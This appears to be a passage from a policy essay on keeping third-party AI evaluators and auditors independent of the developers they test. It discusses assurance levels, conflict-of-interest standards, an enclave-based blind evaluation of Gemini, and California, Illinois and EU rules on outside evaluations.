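The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the most ambitious plan for a profession of AI auditors. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would probably gain work from it. The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an auditor can verify without taking the company's word.

Level 1 matches current best practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. The proposal recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

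Readers can use a label of this kind to judge how far a company could have shaped the evidence beforehand, though the label doesn't stop the company from editing the report. At the highest levels, auditors would sample logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, track computing power to detect undisclosed models, and count any unjustified refusal of access against the company. These checks address withheld evidence, a problem that rules about drafts can't solve. Arconic's most damaging act was to withhold a failed fire test, so the certifier couldn't have included that test in any version of the certificate.

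The proposal would also let the company publish a summary of an audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This is an easy way to address companies reframing the findings. If OpenAI had needed METR to approve its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol results, METR could have insisted on including the three estimates.

The limits on income would be harder to meet. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. If all its clients paid the same amount, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15 percent and eleven to keep each below 10 percent. There may not be that many frontier developers who want audits, so they suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

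The AI Evaluator Forum, which the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. As Brundage and colleagues describe the standard, evaluators' pay may not depend on their results, and evaluators choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, the limits on access and any constraints on publication, so readers would at least know about a veto.

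The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September 2026, when its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* called for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. It also called for developers to bring in several organizations and encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would make a softened finding easier to notice, because the company would have to get the same concession from every evaluator to hide it.

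Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large gaps because it misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with the promise of future access. Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with a fictional evaluator, Andy, who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is testing and worries that he would lose the job and his next invitation if he wrote an unfavorable report.

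The Forum could close most of these gaps by asking for more disclosure and more recusals. It can't fix the problem of future access, because only developers or governments control that access. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether anyone meets the standard. When Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to evaluation projects, the contract terms were not public, so they had to judge independence from what outsiders could see.

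Governments have concentrated on how tests are run. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide to automated tests of AI models, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It says evaluators should keep 20 to 30 percent of the questions for the final result and not look at them while adjusting prompts and settings. They should also record each setting they tried and why they dropped it. These rules make it harder to run a test several ways and report the most convenient score.

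The guide recommends that evaluators catch badly configured models by checking that early results roughly match published evaluations or the developer's own scores, and investigating large differences. This is sensible, and CAISI did something similar with DeepSeek, but it could introduce a bias. If developers tend to publish flattering scores, most of the large differences will be results that look too low, so evaluators will look hardest for errors that hurt the developer. They could avoid this by checking a random sample of matching results just as carefully.

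### The double-blind test of Gemini

AVERI, a research institute headed by Brundage, has tried a technical way to limit what the developer and the evaluator can each see. In a test announced in August 2026, it evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights, using safety questions that Google never saw. MLCommons supplied the questions from an unused reserve.

The test used an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. AVERI and Google first agreed on the code that would run there, and the hardware produced evidence that it was running only that code. The encrypted questions and weights then went into the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

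The technique would prevent a developer from training on the questions or checking the answer key for mistakes, as OpenAI can with much of FrontierMath. If every developer took the test blind, none would have that advantage. But none could point out a broken question either, so more errors would remain unless the evaluator found them. In the formula, *p* would fall for every developer, so comparisons would be fairer but some individual scores would be less accurate.

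MINT also describes the test's weaknesses. Some of Google's code was too complicated to rebuild from open parts, so AVERI accepted code it couldn't fully inspect. Google's own services signed and verified the evidence about what was running. The model fit on a single chip, unlike the largest models. The computing overhead was probably under 5 percent, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

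AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free credits from several of the companies, including Google DeepMind. It gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and no score for Gemini became public. The partners wanted to show that the method worked, so the missing score isn't evidence of a bad result. But an evaluator can keep its questions completely secret from a developer and still publish nothing about how the model did.

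### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These redaction rules apply to the developer's documents, not the evaluator's. SB 53 doesn't require an outside evaluation or give evaluators a right to publish.

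Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations of their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code treats evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the company for money, operations or management and reach their conclusions free from its control. A strict reading of this definition could exclude many evaluators who take fees.

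The Code also limits how long companies can delay publication. Signatories may not retaliate against outside evaluators who study a model on the market and publish their findings, if the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory's disclosure procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the danger. This is close to the fixed time limit that reformers want. But the rule is in the Code's provisions on monitoring after release, so it doesn't clearly protect someone testing an unreleased model. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues listed Meta among those that hadn't signed.

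A regulator with its own power of access would not need the developer's permission. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes a draft rule under which the European Commission's access for evaluations could include a model's weights, the systems that run it and every level of access the company gives its own employees. Of the legal measures here, this would do the most to reduce evaluators' dependence on developers for access, at least for those working on the Commission's behalf.

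Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. MINT reports that from 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission a yearly independent audit and publish a high-level summary. Developers will apparently still hire the auditors, and the summary leaves them a lot of room to reframe the findings.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a license. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

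A licensing body could disqualify an evaluator that repeatedly let clients rewrite its findings. Without one, a developer could more easily hire an inexperienced or friendly firm. Licensing would not make evaluators independent, because developers could still shop among them, as bond issuers do among regulated rating agencies. The case against licensing is that few qualified evaluators exist, and a slow or politically influenced licensing body could keep good ones out. Brundage and colleagues propose that a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" set standards and withdraw accreditation, under rules that governments approve.

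### Developers' objections

Developers doubt that there are enough good evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, that thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and that evaluators' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. These problems are real, and they are a reason to introduce mandatory audits gradually. They are not a reason to give developers a veto, because letting a developer block a report doesn't make the evaluator more accurate.

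They also worry that an evaluator who works for several developers could leak secrets from one to another. Pooled funding or assignment would make it more common for developers to share an evaluator. Companies planning mergers have a similar problem and give sensitive files to "clean teams", people who take no part in the decisions that the information could influence. AI evaluators could use clean teams too, or work on the developer's premises. Working on site protects secrets well but leaves the developer in control of the desks and computers, so the contract should specify who keeps the notes.

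Perhaps the most serious objection is that a developer who has to accept all these rules may stop inviting evaluators. This is a real risk as long as participation is voluntary, and METR has made concessions because of it. Evaluators can respond by agreeing on common terms, as American medical schools largely did with the veto, so that a developer can't get better terms by going to another evaluator. They can also publish the names of companies that refuse. Both tactics depend on evaluators keeping to the agreed terms when any one of them could gain access by giving in.
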